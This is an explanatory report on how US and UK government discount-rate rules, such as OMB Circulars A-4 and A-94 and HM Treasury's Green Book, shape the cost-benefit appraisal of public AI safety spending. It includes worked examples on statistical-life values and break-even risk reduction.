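# Government discount rates, catastrophe risk and the appraisal of AI safety spending

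## What an official appraisal calculates

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a public project is worth its cost. Officials list the project's expected costs and benefits, put money values on as much of both as they can, and compare the totals. Costs usually fall early and benefits late, so officials compare sums from different years using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down a future cost or benefit to give its value today. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules in Circulars A-4 and A-94. In the United Kingdom, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, sets them in a manual called the Green Book. Both governments have changed their rules since 2025.

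The discount rate matters most when benefits are distant, and the benefits of spending to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence may be very distant. The catastrophe might come in five years, in fifty, or never. Such spending lowers the probability of a very large loss, but if a programme succeeds, nobody will be able to observe the disaster it prevented.

Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, ministers set an objective and officials compare the options for reaching it, always including "business as usual", the outcome if the government does nothing new. Officials estimate each option's effect on the wellbeing of UK residents, including their health and security as well as their income. Subtracting discounted costs from discounted benefits gives the option's net present social value, and dividing discounted benefits by discounted costs gives its benefit-cost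 ratio. Officials weigh these numbers against the effects they could not price, the risks and the cost to the public finances, so a high ratio alone is not enough for approval.

### Present value

The central formula is short. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that HM Treasury commissioned, write it this way:

Present value = (expected benefits in year t − expected costs in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

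Here r is the discount rate and t the number of years until the money arrives. The fraction 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t is the discount factor, or what £1 of benefit in year t is worth today. Take £100 that arrives in ten years. At 7%, (1.07)^10 is about 1.97, and £100 divided by 1.97 is about £51. At 3% the same £100 is worth about £74, and at 2% about £82. The differences widen with time, as these values of a future £100 at constant rates show:

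| £100 arriving in | Worth today at 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £82 | £74 | £51 |
| 30 years | £55 | £41 | £13 |
| 50 years | £37 | £23 | £3 |

Over ten years, moving from 7% to 2% raises the value of a benefit by about 60%. Over fifty years it raises it elevenfold.

"Expected" here means an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-four chance of £100 counts as £25. The chance that a programme prevents a disaster therefore belongs in the numerator. Freeman and Groom want the discount rate in the denominator to reflect only how far off a benefit is and how closely it moves with society's overall fortunes.

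All the rates here are real, meaning that the appraiser removes inflation from the sums before discounting them. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) warns that adding the inflation rate to the discount rate and applying the total gives a wrong answer.

### Two ways to justify a rate

One justification for discounting is that a society that gives up consumption today for a later benefit will want something extra in return. The social time preference rate is how much extra it wants for each year it waits.

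The other approach uses the social opportunity cost rate, which HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025) describes as the return that funds would earn if the government left them in the private sector. Suppose a government taxes away £100 that a company would have invested at 7%. After ten years, the company would have had £197. A public project that turns the £100 into £150 in the same ten years makes a profit, but it leaves society poorer than if the company had kept the money.

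The argument holds for money that would otherwise have been invested, but much tax money comes out of household spending. There is also no single private return. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 inflation-linked UK government bonds yielded about 2% a year in real terms, and that investors in shares could expect about 5 percentage points more, or about 7%. Most of that gap is compensation for bearing risk. An appraiser who adopts the opportunity-cost approach therefore still has to decide which private investment the public project resembles.

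The UK used the opportunity-cost approach until 2003 and has used time preference since. Freeman and Groom trace the older approach to the early 1970s, when the Treasury worried that nationalised industries were earning less than private firms. They favour keeping time preference as the basis for the rate and using market yields as a check, partly because the inputs to a time preference rate are hard to measure. In 2026 their time preference estimate for a riskless project was 1.875%, close to the comparable bond yield of slightly over 2%. The two may diverge in future, since yields also move for reasons that have little to do with social welfare, such as the central bank's bond purchases in recent years.

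### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the time preference rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ (delta), is impatience, the preference for having a benefit sooner even if people will be no richer later. HM Treasury cites plausible values from 0% to 1% and has used 0.5%. The dispute over this term is as much ethical as empirical. On one view, it should be zero when a government weighs one generation against another, because people's wellbeing counts equally whenever they are born. The Stern Review, the UK government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, took that position on large and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Freeman and Groom keep 0.5% but concede that there is little good evidence on what the public prefers.

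The second term, μg, reflects the expectation that people will be richer in the future. Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ (mu) measures how fast an extra pound loses value as a person's consumption rises. If μ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If μ is 1.25, it does about 42% as much good.

The rule follows from these definitions. If consumption per person grows at a rate of g a year, growth alone makes an extra pound in year t worth (1 + g)^(−μt) of an extra pound today, and impatience multiplies that by (1 + δ)^(−t). The markdown for each year is therefore (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^μ, which for small percentages is very close to 1 + δ + μg. With growth of 2% a year, consumption doubles in 35 years, and if μ is 1, an extra pound will then do half the good it does now. If δ is also 0.5%, the rule gives a rate of 2.5%. The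 Green Book has long added 1 percentage point to this for catastrophic risk, which made the headline rate 3.5% until the Treasury lowered it to 3% in October 2026.

All of the inputs are uncertain. Freeman and Groom consider growth of 1% to 1.75% plausible for the UK, with μ between 1 and 1.5 and δ at either 0% or 0.5%. The lowest values give a discount rate of 1% and the highest give about 3.1%, before any adjustment for risk. Faster expected growth raises the rate, while an expected fall in consumption makes the rule's second term negative.

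### The value of a statistical life

To compare a safety programme with its cost, officials need a money value for deaths prevented. They derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, using surveys or behaviour such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life or, in the UK, the value of a prevented fatality. It is a price for a change in risk, and HM Treasury says officials should not use it in emergencies or rescues.

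The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012, in line with prices and real incomes.

British values are much lower. The Green Book refers appraisers to a Department for Transport data book, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, also publishes values. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2.264 million in 2025 prices. Of this, £1.694 million is the human cost, and the rest covers items such as lost output and insurance. At $1.35 to the pound, the US figure is about £10.5 million, more than four and a half times the British one. For a benefit ten years away, this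 gap changes the result far more than cutting the discount rate from 7% to 2%.

Officials can also count years of life instead of deaths. The health department values a year in full health at £70,000, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). At that rate, 40 lost years of full health come to £2.8 million before discounting, which is not far from the HSE figure. The two methods give very different values for the very old.

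### The sum for preventing a catastrophe

With these pieces an appraiser can write down the benefit of a programme that makes a catastrophe less likely:

Benefit = cut in probability × people saved × value per life × discount factor

A hypothetical programme lowers the probability of a disaster ten years from now from 1% to 0.99%. The disaster would kill one million people in the UK, so this cut of 1 in 10,000 saves 100 lives on average. At £2.264 million each, those lives are worth about £226 million in the year of the disaster. The present value is £168 million at a 3% discount rate and £115 million at 7%. If the programme costs £100 million, its benefit exceeds its cost at either rate. If the true cut in probability were a tenth as large, the benefit would be £17 million or less and the programme would fail at both rates.

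The cut in probability is also the number that officials know least about. There is no market price for it and no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. One response is to turn the sum round and calculate how large the cut would have to be:

Break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (people saved × value per life × discount factor)

The Green Book already calls for this kind of calculation. It uses the term "switching values" for the values of key assumptions at which an option is no longer worth the money. Decision makers then only have to judge whether the programme is likely to meet the threshold.

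A real appraisal would have to calculate the benefit year by year and add up the results, because a catastrophe could strike in any year. The value per life should probably also rise over time, because people pay more for safety as their incomes rise. If it rises by 1.5% a year, a 3% discount rate reduces the value of future lives by only about 1.5% a year. Counting injuries and economic damage, which the simple version leaves out, would add to the benefit. The appraiser must separately decide whether "people saved" includes foreigners and people not yet born, and that decision can change the answer by more than any discount rate in official use.

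### The spending in question

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is central to the UK government's work on AI safety. It studies what advanced AI systems can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In its research spending plans of October 2025, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations. A year later the government promised a further £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) links this money to testing new systems and developing technical standards, but doesn't give a period for spending it. The same package put £165 million into defences against biological threats and £130 million into two cyber security schemes.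 Some of that may also reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the total depends on which spending the appraiser counts as AI safety.

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, gives the existing budget as $10 million. The larger request still needed approval on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the Senate's version of the spending bill was a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*,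 2026).

CAISI tests commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but its focus areas also include AI adoption across the US economy and competition with China (NIST, 2026). An appraiser who counted its whole budget as spending on catastrophe prevention would overstate the cost of prevention.

These sums are small compared with the official values placed on saving lives. The UK institute's £60 million a year equals the value of about 27 prevented deaths at the HSE figure. CAISI's $11.0 million is less than the value of one statistical life.

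The budget documents contain no cost-benefit analysis of either body. DSIT's plans quote a return of £8 in net benefits for each pound of public research money, but that is an average for all public research and development. Gates and Szakal set out CAISI's tasks and funding without estimating benefits. A fuller analysis may exist elsewhere. UK departments must follow the Green Book and its guidance on business cases for any significant spending, so DSIT should have a business case for the institute, whether or not it has published one. It need not put a price on lives saved. HM Treasury accepts that the benefits of national security spending are often hard to value in money, and officials typically assess defence proposals by comparing the costs of different ways to reach a given goal. If DSIT treats AI security in the same way, its business case may not include the sum above.

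## The US rules: Circulars A-4 and A-94

Circular A-4 covers regulations and Circular A-94 covers spending programmes. Any cost-benefit analysis of a request by CAISI for a larger budget to test AI systems would fall under A-94, while the analysis of a federal rule requiring AI developers to hold a licence would fall under A-4. The versions now in force set a main discount rate of 7% for spending programmes and require agencies proposing regulations to report results at both 3% and 7%.

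Formally, both circulars cover regulatory analysis. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), the version of A-94 now in force, includes it because OMB wrote that version before A-4 existed. OMB removed the overlap when it rewrote both circulars in 2023, and its *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023) left regulations to A-4 alone. The overlap came back in 2025 with the return to the 1992 text, but A-4 is still the later and more detailed guidance on regulations.

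### Two rates for regulations

OMB issued A-4 in September 2003 and told agencies to calculate a regulation's net benefits twice, using discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents the social rate of time preference and the 7% rate the average pre-tax return on private capital, according to *Comments for the Record*, a submission to OMB by the American Action Forum, a think tank. The two rates correspond to the two justifications for discounting set out earlier, and OMB did not choose between them.

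Which rate fits better depends on who bears the cost. If a licensing rule makes AI services more expensive and households cut back on other things, society loses consumption, and 3% fits better. If developers pay for compliance by building fewer data centres, society loses investment, and 7% fits better. The choice can determine whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. If a rule costs $100 million now and prevents $300 million of damage in thirty years, the benefit is worth about $124 million today at 3%, which exceeds the cost, but only about $39 million at 7%.

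For rules with important effects on future generations, the 2003 text also allows agencies to check their results at a lower but positive rate. They must still report the results at 3% and 7%.

### Where the 2% rate came from

In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB replaced both circulars and made 2% the default rate for regulations. OMB's *Default Social Rate of Time Preference Estimates* (2023), an appendix to the new A-4, calculates the average real yield on ten-year US government bonds from 1993 to 2022. For 2003 onwards, OMB used inflation-protected bonds, whose yield is already real. For the earlier years, it subtracted consumer price inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. The average was 1.7%.

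OMB then added 0.3 percentage points because it preferred to measure inflation with the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index rather than the consumer price index. The PCE index usually rises more slowly, so using it gives a higher real yield.

OMB estimated the 2% rate with a method close to the one behind the old 3% rate. The White House said, in an announcement reposted by the American Economic Association, that the only differences were the use of inflation-protected bonds and the new index, and that both had raised the estimate. The drop from 3% to 2% therefore came from the long fall in real interest rates. OMB planned to update the rate every three years so that it would not become outdated again, with the first update due in 2026.

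### The shadow price of capital

OMB also stopped using 7% to represent lost private investment. Agencies were instead to use the shadow price of capital, which is the present value of the consumption society loses when private investment falls by $1. It exceeds $1 because investments earn more than people's discount rate. A dollar that earns 7% for one year becomes $1.07, which at a 2% discount rate is worth about $1.05 today. If the owner would have left the money invested for longer, society loses more.

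To apply a shadow price of capital, an analyst estimates how much of a programme's costs fall on investment and how much of its benefits add to investment, multiplies those parts by the shadow price, and discounts all costs and benefits at the time preference rate. OMB's draft recommended shadow prices of 1 and 1.2. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, criticised these figures as the wrong tool.

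A hypothetical programme costs $100 million now, all of which companies would otherwise have invested, and brings a benefit of $400 million in fifty years. At 7% the benefit is worth about $14 million today, so the programme fails badly. With a shadow price of 1.2 the cost rises to $120 million, but at 2% the benefit is worth about $149 million and the programme passes. The shadow price raises the cost only once, whereas discounting at 7% compounds over all fifty years.

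In 1992 OMB already called the shadow price the "analytically preferred" way to capture effects on private investment, but agencies needed OMB's agreement to use it instead of the 7% rate. This rule again applies to spending programmes. The method is hard to apply because agencies must find out where a programme's money comes from. In 2023 OMB acknowledged that this would often not be feasible and suggested testing a range of values.

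### Lower rates for the distant future

The 2023 version of A-4 set declining discount rates for distant benefits. The rate was 2.0% through 2079 and 1.9% from 2080. It then fell in steps, reaching 1.5% in 2126 and 1.1% in 2164, where it stayed until the published schedule ended in 2172.

The discount rate declines over longer periods because future interest rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A benefit of $100 in a hundred years is worth $37 today at 1% and $5 at 3%, or $21 on average. A constant rate of about 1.6% would also give $21, even though the two rates average 2%. Over longer periods, the 3% case contributes almost nothing to the average value, so the equivalent constant rate moves closer to 1%. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for the interest rate, averaged the discount factors and calculated the yearly rates that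 reproduce those averages.

Discounted over the full 150 years from 2023 to 2172, $100 is worth $7.88 under the schedule, $5.13 at a constant 2%, and less than one cent at 7%. The schedule used the full 2% for every year up to 2079 and lower rates only after that, so a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next fifty years would have gained nothing from it.

### The 2023 rates for spending programmes

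OMB's *Appendix D* (2023), which set the rates for the new A-94, reserved the 2% discount rate for analyses that had already adjusted benefits and costs for risk, so a research budget would not automatically have qualified for it. All other analyses had to use 3.1% unless OMB approved a different rate for a particular project.

The extra 1.1 points were a risk premium, which OMB calculated by multiplying 2.5%, its estimate of the return that investors demand for bearing market risk, by 0.45, its estimate of how closely the benefits of government investment move with the market. The 2025 reversal therefore raised the rate for a typical spending programme from 3.1% to 7%. The present value of a $100 benefit in thirty years fell from $40 to $13.

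Agencies could also use declining rates for a spending programme if important benefits or costs lay several decades away, but they had to consult OMB first.

### Objections to the lower rate

OMB's April 2023 draft of Circular A-4 proposed a default discount rate of 1.7%, and nine outside experts reviewed it. One of them, the economist Glenn Blomquist, collected their comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2024). He sees a near consensus that the core rate should be about 3%, with tests at other rates.

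The comments he quotes show less agreement than that. Joseph Cordes, Scott Farrow and William Pizer proposed a default of 3%. Kenneth Gillingham and Kip Viscusi preferred 2%, though Viscusi wanted agencies to report results at 3% as well. Christina Romer suggested a range of 2% to 3%. Pizer's 3% combined a riskless rate of 2% with a premium of about 1 point, almost exactly what OMB adopted for spending programmes. Gillingham also advised OMB against returning to the old rates of 3% and 7%. Reviewers agreed more widely that 1.7% was too precise, and several objected to relying on a single rate.

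Another complaint was that government bond yields are a poor guide to how the public discounts the future. Blomquist pointed out that many people, particularly those on low incomes, face much higher interest rates. Romer and Cordes argued that years of expansionary monetary policy had held bond yields down, making the thirty-year average too low. Their argument looks weaker now. President Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, forecast a real yield of 1.6% on ten-year government bonds in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, published in March 2026, well after the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases had ended. A forecast made for a president's budget may be optimistic, but this one is much closer to 1.7% than to 3%.

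OMB's final text addressed some of the objections. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) traces the changes. OMB raised the default rate from 1.7% to 2.0% by switching to the PCE index, which it said better reflects how shoppers replace goods whose prices have risen. Most reviewers had given other reasons for raising the rate. OMB still based the rate on bond yields, but it added guidance on adjusting the rate for risk, partly in line with Pizer's proposal.

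Cordes asked whether agencies could use the Ramsey rule instead of the default, since the rule's result depends entirely on the inputs they choose. OMB then deleted the passages offering the rule as an alternative. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, also criticises the draft's declining schedule, because its shape depends heavily on assumptions about future rates that OMB had barely justified. OMB kept a declining schedule and published the assumptions of its interest rate model in the appendix.

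In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's comment, James Broughel made a more basic objection, arguing that lost investment calls for a higher discount rate, not a one-off increase in cost. He and a co-author had estimated that private capital earns 7% a year and that owners reinvest 80% of the return, so capital grows by 5.6% a year. He wanted OMB to recommend 5.6% as the discount rate. On his assumptions, $100 of lost investment would have grown to about $1,500 in fifty years, so a shadow price of 1.2 would be far too low.

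The dispute therefore depends partly on how long owners keep reinvesting their returns. If they soon spend the proceeds, a small increase in the programme's estimated cost is enough to account for the lost investment, but if they reinvest for generations, distant benefits have to be very large to justify the loss. The dispute also depends on how much of the cost comes out of investment. If the taxes mostly reduce household spending, even Broughel's assumptions give little support for discounting all of a programme's benefits at 5.6% or 7%.

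### The reversal in 2025

On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025). Section 6(b) required OMB's director to revoke the 2023 version of A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February, according to Febrizio and colleagues. The 2023 version had applied to newly proposed rules since March 2024, but to most final rules only since January 1, 2025.

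That section of the order did not cover A-94, the circular on spending. Two months later, on April 8, 2025, Vought (2025) revoked the 2023 text with immediate effect and reinstated the October 1992 text in a one-paragraph memorandum, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. He gave no reason for the change and no new evidence on the rate of return.

| Circular | Applies to | Main discount rates | Status in December 2026 |
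|---|---|---|---|
| A-4 (2003) | Regulations | 3% and 7% | In force |
| A-94 (1992) | Spending programmes | 7% | In force |
| A-4 (2023) | Regulations | 2%, falling to 1.1% after 2163 | Revoked |
| A-94 (2023) | Spending programmes | 3.1%, or 2% after adjusting for risk | Revoked |

Opponents have questioned whether the president could revoke A-4 by order. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, argues in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act limits his power to do so. The act concerns guidance on regulations, so even if EDGI is right, the lower rates would not obviously return for spending programmes.

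Cordes thinks that the 2003 circular still gives useful guidance but that OMB could have improved it. This fairly describes the position on discount rates, since the reviewers disagreed about the 1.7% rate but none of the comments Blomquist quotes defends 7% as the main rate.

### What the 1992 text requires

The restored A-94 applies to programmes whose measurable benefits or costs last three years or more. Its 7% rate approximates the pre-tax return on an average private investment in the years before 1992. OMB promised to reflect significant changes in that return in later updates, but left the rate at 7% until 2023.

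The higher rate makes it harder for a programme to pass. If the value per life stays the same, moving from 3.1% to 7% raises the break-even risk reduction by about 45% for a disaster ten years away and triples it for one thirty years away.

OMB's 1992 text also requires agencies to repeat the analysis, as a supplementary calculation, with public spending multiplied by 1.25. Taxes discourage work and investment, so taking $1 in tax costs society more than $1, and OMB put the extra burden at 25 cents. In the supplementary calculation, the $28.0 million request for CAISI would count as $35 million.

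The rules allow some flexibility. Agencies should show how the result changes at other discount rates, so an analyst may report results at 2% or 3% alongside the required 7%. OMB says that agencies should "generally" avoid programmes whose costs exceed their benefits, which leaves room for exceptions.

The exemptions cover only water projects, federal energy management and the purchase of commercial services, each of which has its own rules. They would not cover a programme of AI safety research. The water exemption does show that the government accepts a different rate for one type of long-term spending. The Congressional Research Service (2016) describes a formula for water projects that dates from 1962 and follows the yield on long-term government bonds. The formula gave a rate of 3.125% in fiscal 2016 and 3.25% in fiscal 2026, according to PRIA's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources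 Planning* (2026). Critics want a rate closer to private returns. Defenders reply that dams and levees are public investments with long-lasting benefits, an argument that would apply equally to preventing a catastrophe.

### When agencies use Treasury borrowing rates

An agency can avoid the 7% rate if it only has to find the cheapest way to reach a given goal, which the 1992 text calls cost-effectiveness analysis. This method is appropriate when all the options bring the same benefits, or when they have the same effects but nobody can put a dollar value on them. OMB gives the choice between defence systems as an example.

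For these comparisons, agencies discount at the government's borrowing cost. The real rates for 2026 are 1.1% for a three-year project, 1.6% for ten years and 2.0% for twenty or thirty years. Agencies may use the thirty-year rate for longer projects.

A lower discount rate favours paying early. Suppose CAISI needs capacity to test AI models for the next ten years. It could build a facility for $50 million now or pay a contractor $6 million at the end of each year. At 1.6%, the contractor's fees have a present value of about $55 million, so building is cheaper. At 7%, their present value is about $42 million, so hiring the contractor is cheaper.

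Cost-effectiveness analysis suits AI safety work because it requires no estimate of the probability of catastrophe. But it cannot show whether the testing is worth $50 million. Someone has to decide that first, and if an agency wants to support the decision by valuing the lives saved, it has to discount them at 7%.

Treasury rates also apply to investments that save the government money. If a programme both cuts federal costs and protects the public, and the agency can separate the two effects, it may discount the savings at the Treasury rate but must still discount the public benefits at 7%.

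### Later guidance and the role of Congress

Vought's memorandum of March 6, 2026 appears to be OMB's most recent guidance on discount rates. It updated only the Treasury borrowing rates, which Vought said do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment. OMB does not appear to have reissued either circular by early December 2026. The 2003 text of A-4 and the 1992 text of A-94 remain in force, although a future director could replace A-94 as quickly as Vought did.

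Neither circular binds Congress. Executive agencies must follow A-94 in analyses they send to OMB to support budget requests or legislation. It is only a suggestion for their internal planning, and universities and companies with federal grants or contracts do not have to follow it. A poor result at a 7% discount rate could lead OMB to cut a proposal before the president's budget reaches Congress. Congress can then fund CAISI at the requested $28.0 million, at more or at nothing, without any cost-benefit analysis.

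Congress also gets advice that does not depend on OMB's rates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, adopted a policy of using the interest rate on government debt with a maturity similar to the programme's length as its base-case discount rate. For a thirty-year programme, that rate would be 2.0% in real terms under the 2026 forecast.

Congress could also pass a law setting a lower rate for appraising catastrophe prevention, since A-94 does not override practices that a law prescribes. It could do the same for regulations, where A-4 otherwise applies even if Congress has ordered an agency to write the rule.

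## The UK rules: the Green Book before and after October 2026

UK officials use HM Treasury's Green Book to assess both spending and regulations, whereas the US has a separate circular for each. They would therefore apply the same discount rate to a bigger budget for the AI Security Institute and to a law requiring AI developers to hold a licence. The headline rate was 3.5% from 2003 until October 2026 and is now 3%.

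### How the Treasury built the 3.5% rate

The Treasury started from the Ramsey rule and added a term called L, an allowance for catastrophic risk:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

The 2% growth figure was the average yearly rise in UK consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. The Treasury was still using it in 2026, after many years of slower growth.

The discount rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Each rate applied only to the years in its own band. To value £100 arriving in year 50, an official discounted it at 3% for the 20 years back to year 30, which gave £55, and then at 3.5% for the other 30 years, which gave about £20. Using 3% for all 50 years would have given £23, which is too high.

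Since 2018 the Treasury has also limited present value calculations to 125 years. The limit makes little difference to a steady benefit. At the old rates, £1 a year for ever is worth about £31 today, and the years after year 125 contribute about £1.10 of that. The limit removes much more from a benefit that grows every year, as the value of a life saved may.

Health benefits had their own discount rate of 1.5%. The Treasury reasoned that people do not get less out of good health as they get richer, so it left out the growth term and kept only impatience and L. A health benefit of £100 in thirty years was therefore worth £64 today, compared with £36 for any other benefit of the same size.

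HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) required a second calculation for projects with effects more than 50 years away that would permanently shift a large amount of wealth between generations. Officials repeated the sum with impatience set to zero, which lowered the discount rate for the first 30 years to 3%. That is now the headline rate for all projects.

### Why the Treasury ordered a review

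In 2025 the Treasury reviewed the whole Green Book, partly to check whether its rules were fair to places outside London and the south-east of England. According to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*, some of the people it consulted worried that the high discount rate "unfairly undermines" long-term schemes meant to transform an area or an industry. In June 2025 the Treasury promised an independent review of the rate.

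In December 2025 James Murray, then chief secretary to the Treasury, appointed Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review discounting. They had written the Treasury's previous review of the subject with Michael Spackman, published in 2018, after which the discount rate stayed at 3.5%.

This time Freeman and Groom had six months. They reviewed the academic literature and other countries' rules, surveyed a wide range of interested parties, held panels with leading economists, and recalculated the models behind the rate. They also tested their preliminary conclusions with the Treasury and a group of Green Book users. Their summary, dated 30 June 2026, is 15 pages long, and EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports another 245 pages of technical annexes.

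The Treasury did not control the review's conclusions and was free to reject them. But the review began with a complaint that the rate was too high, so a sceptic might suspect that the reviewers were always going to recommend a lower one. A better test of the lower figure is whether its derivation holds up.

### How Freeman and Groom reached 3%

Freeman and Groom first chose a growth rate of 1.5% a year for consumption per person. In Bank of England data, consumption per person has grown more slowly than 2% a year over the past 50 years, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expects slow growth to continue. Freeman and Groom also pointed out that some departments were already assuming slower growth when they forecast the benefits of their projects than when they discounted those benefits.

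The lower growth figure alone would have cut the rate by half a percentage point, but raising μ offset most of that. The old value of 1 was at the bottom of the range that recent evidence supports. The Green Book already used a higher value, 1.3, for the closely related purpose of deciding how much more an extra pound counts when it goes to a poor household than to a rich one. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both purposes. The growth term is then 1.25 × 1.5%, or 1.875%, slightly below the old 2%.

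Next they subtracted 0.5 points for rare economic disasters, such as a very deep recession. If there is a small chance that people will be much poorer in thirty years, a benefit that is certain to arrive then becomes more valuable, because they might badly need it. Households that fear a slump save more for the same reason.

These steps gave 1.875% for a riskless project. Freeman and Groom did not want the Treasury to take the formula too literally, so they compared the result with market yields, their survey and foreign guidance, and settled on 2%. They then added 1 percentage point because most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well. Projects that bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing badly, which they call social insurance projects, would get a rate of 1.5%.

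| Percentage points | Green Book until October 2026 | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience (δ) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth term (μg) | 2.0 | 1.875 |
| Rare disasters | none | −0.5 |
| Adjustment after comparing other evidence | none | +0.125 |
| Catastrophic risk (L) | 1.0 | none |
| Systematic risk of the project | none | 1.0 |
| **Headline rate** | **3.5** | **3.0** |

The growth term fell by an eighth of a percentage point, and the final adjustment added an eighth back. A one-point term for project risk replaced the one-point term for catastrophic risk. These changes cancel out, so on paper the whole cut in the discount rate comes from the new half-point deduction for rare disasters.

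The term is also hard to measure. Freeman and Groom consider anything from −1 to 0 plausible, which would put the riskless rate between about 1.4% and 2.4%. Bond yields also support their 2%. In June 2026 inflation-linked government bonds yielded 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over twenty or thirty. Someone who rejected the disaster adjustment altogether would still have to explain why the government should use a riskless rate well above its borrowing rate.

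The UK's 3% rate is close to OMB's 2023 rate of 3.1% for spending programmes. Both consist of 2% plus an allowance for risk. The US went back to 7% in April 2025, eighteen months before the UK adopted its rate.

### Rates for later years

Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Each rate includes one percentage point for project risk. The riskless part declines from 2% to 1.5% and then 1.25%.

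They did not recommend any discount rate for effects more than about 125 years away. For projects with such effects, they want a fuller method, which they call explicit welfare analysis. In principle, an analyst estimates how well off people would be in each future period with and without the project, converts both estimates into wellbeing, and compares the totals. A discount rate is a shortcut for this. It works well when a project is small compared with the economy and the analyst has a reasonable idea of how fast incomes will grow. Neither condition holds for a project whose effects last for centuries.

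The same advice applies to unusually large or complex projects, even if they are shorter. Freeman and Groom mention nuclear decommissioning and schemes intended to transform an economy. They also say the work should be in proportion to the project. The AI Security Institute's budget is small by government standards, but the disaster it is supposed to make less likely could be enormous. Officials would probably use the standard schedule if they considered only the cost, but not if they considered the size of the possible loss.

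### One rate for every department

Under the recommendations, a department could not choose a lower rate on the grounds that its work is especially important. Freeman and Groom want the rate to reflect only delay and risk, and the estimate of the benefit to include everything else. If clean rivers will become scarcer, for example, officials should give them a higher price in later years and then discount that price at the normal rate.

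To use a different rate, a department would have to persuade the Treasury either that it can measure the particular risk of its project or that the project is social insurance. DSIT could not get a lower rate for AI safety by arguing that future generations matter.

The separate discount rate for health would also end. Officials would convert each year's health benefits into money, using a value of health that rises over time, and discount the result at 3% like everything else. The effect depends on how fast that value rises. If it grows by 2% a year, future health loses about 1% of its value for each year of delay, less than under the old health rate. If it grows by 1.5%, in line with the new forecast for incomes, the loss is almost the same as before. Freeman and Groom accept 2% as a possible default but want the Treasury to estimate the figure properly.

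Some health economists doubt that health and money should be treated together in this way. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion published in November 2026, Hayden Holmes says that people cannot save or trade health as they can money. Holmes thinks many would accept slightly worse health now for better health when they are old, which is the reverse of impatience. This is a good reason to be careful with the 0.5% for impatience, but a weaker objection to pricing health in pounds, because the Treasury already does that whenever it compares a hospital with a road.

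For a programme that saves lives, whether the value of the benefit grows over time can matter more than the headline discount rate. The cut from 3.5% to 3% raises the present value of a £100 benefit received in thirty years from £36 to £41. If the value of the benefit also grows by 1.5% a year, its present value rises to about £64.

### The advice to stop testing other rates

Freeman and Groom also recommended that officials stop recalculating their results at alternative discount rates. In their view, the present value should be a single number that reflects the Treasury's best judgement of what is good for society. If a project affects future generations, they recommended that officials show ministers its undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that ministers can discuss fairness directly.

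The Treasury added a discount rate test to the Green Book in February 2026. In an April notice, *Forthcoming change* (2026), the Department for Transport announced that it would build the test into its own guidance for transport projects. Two months later, however, Freeman and Groom advised dropping such tests.

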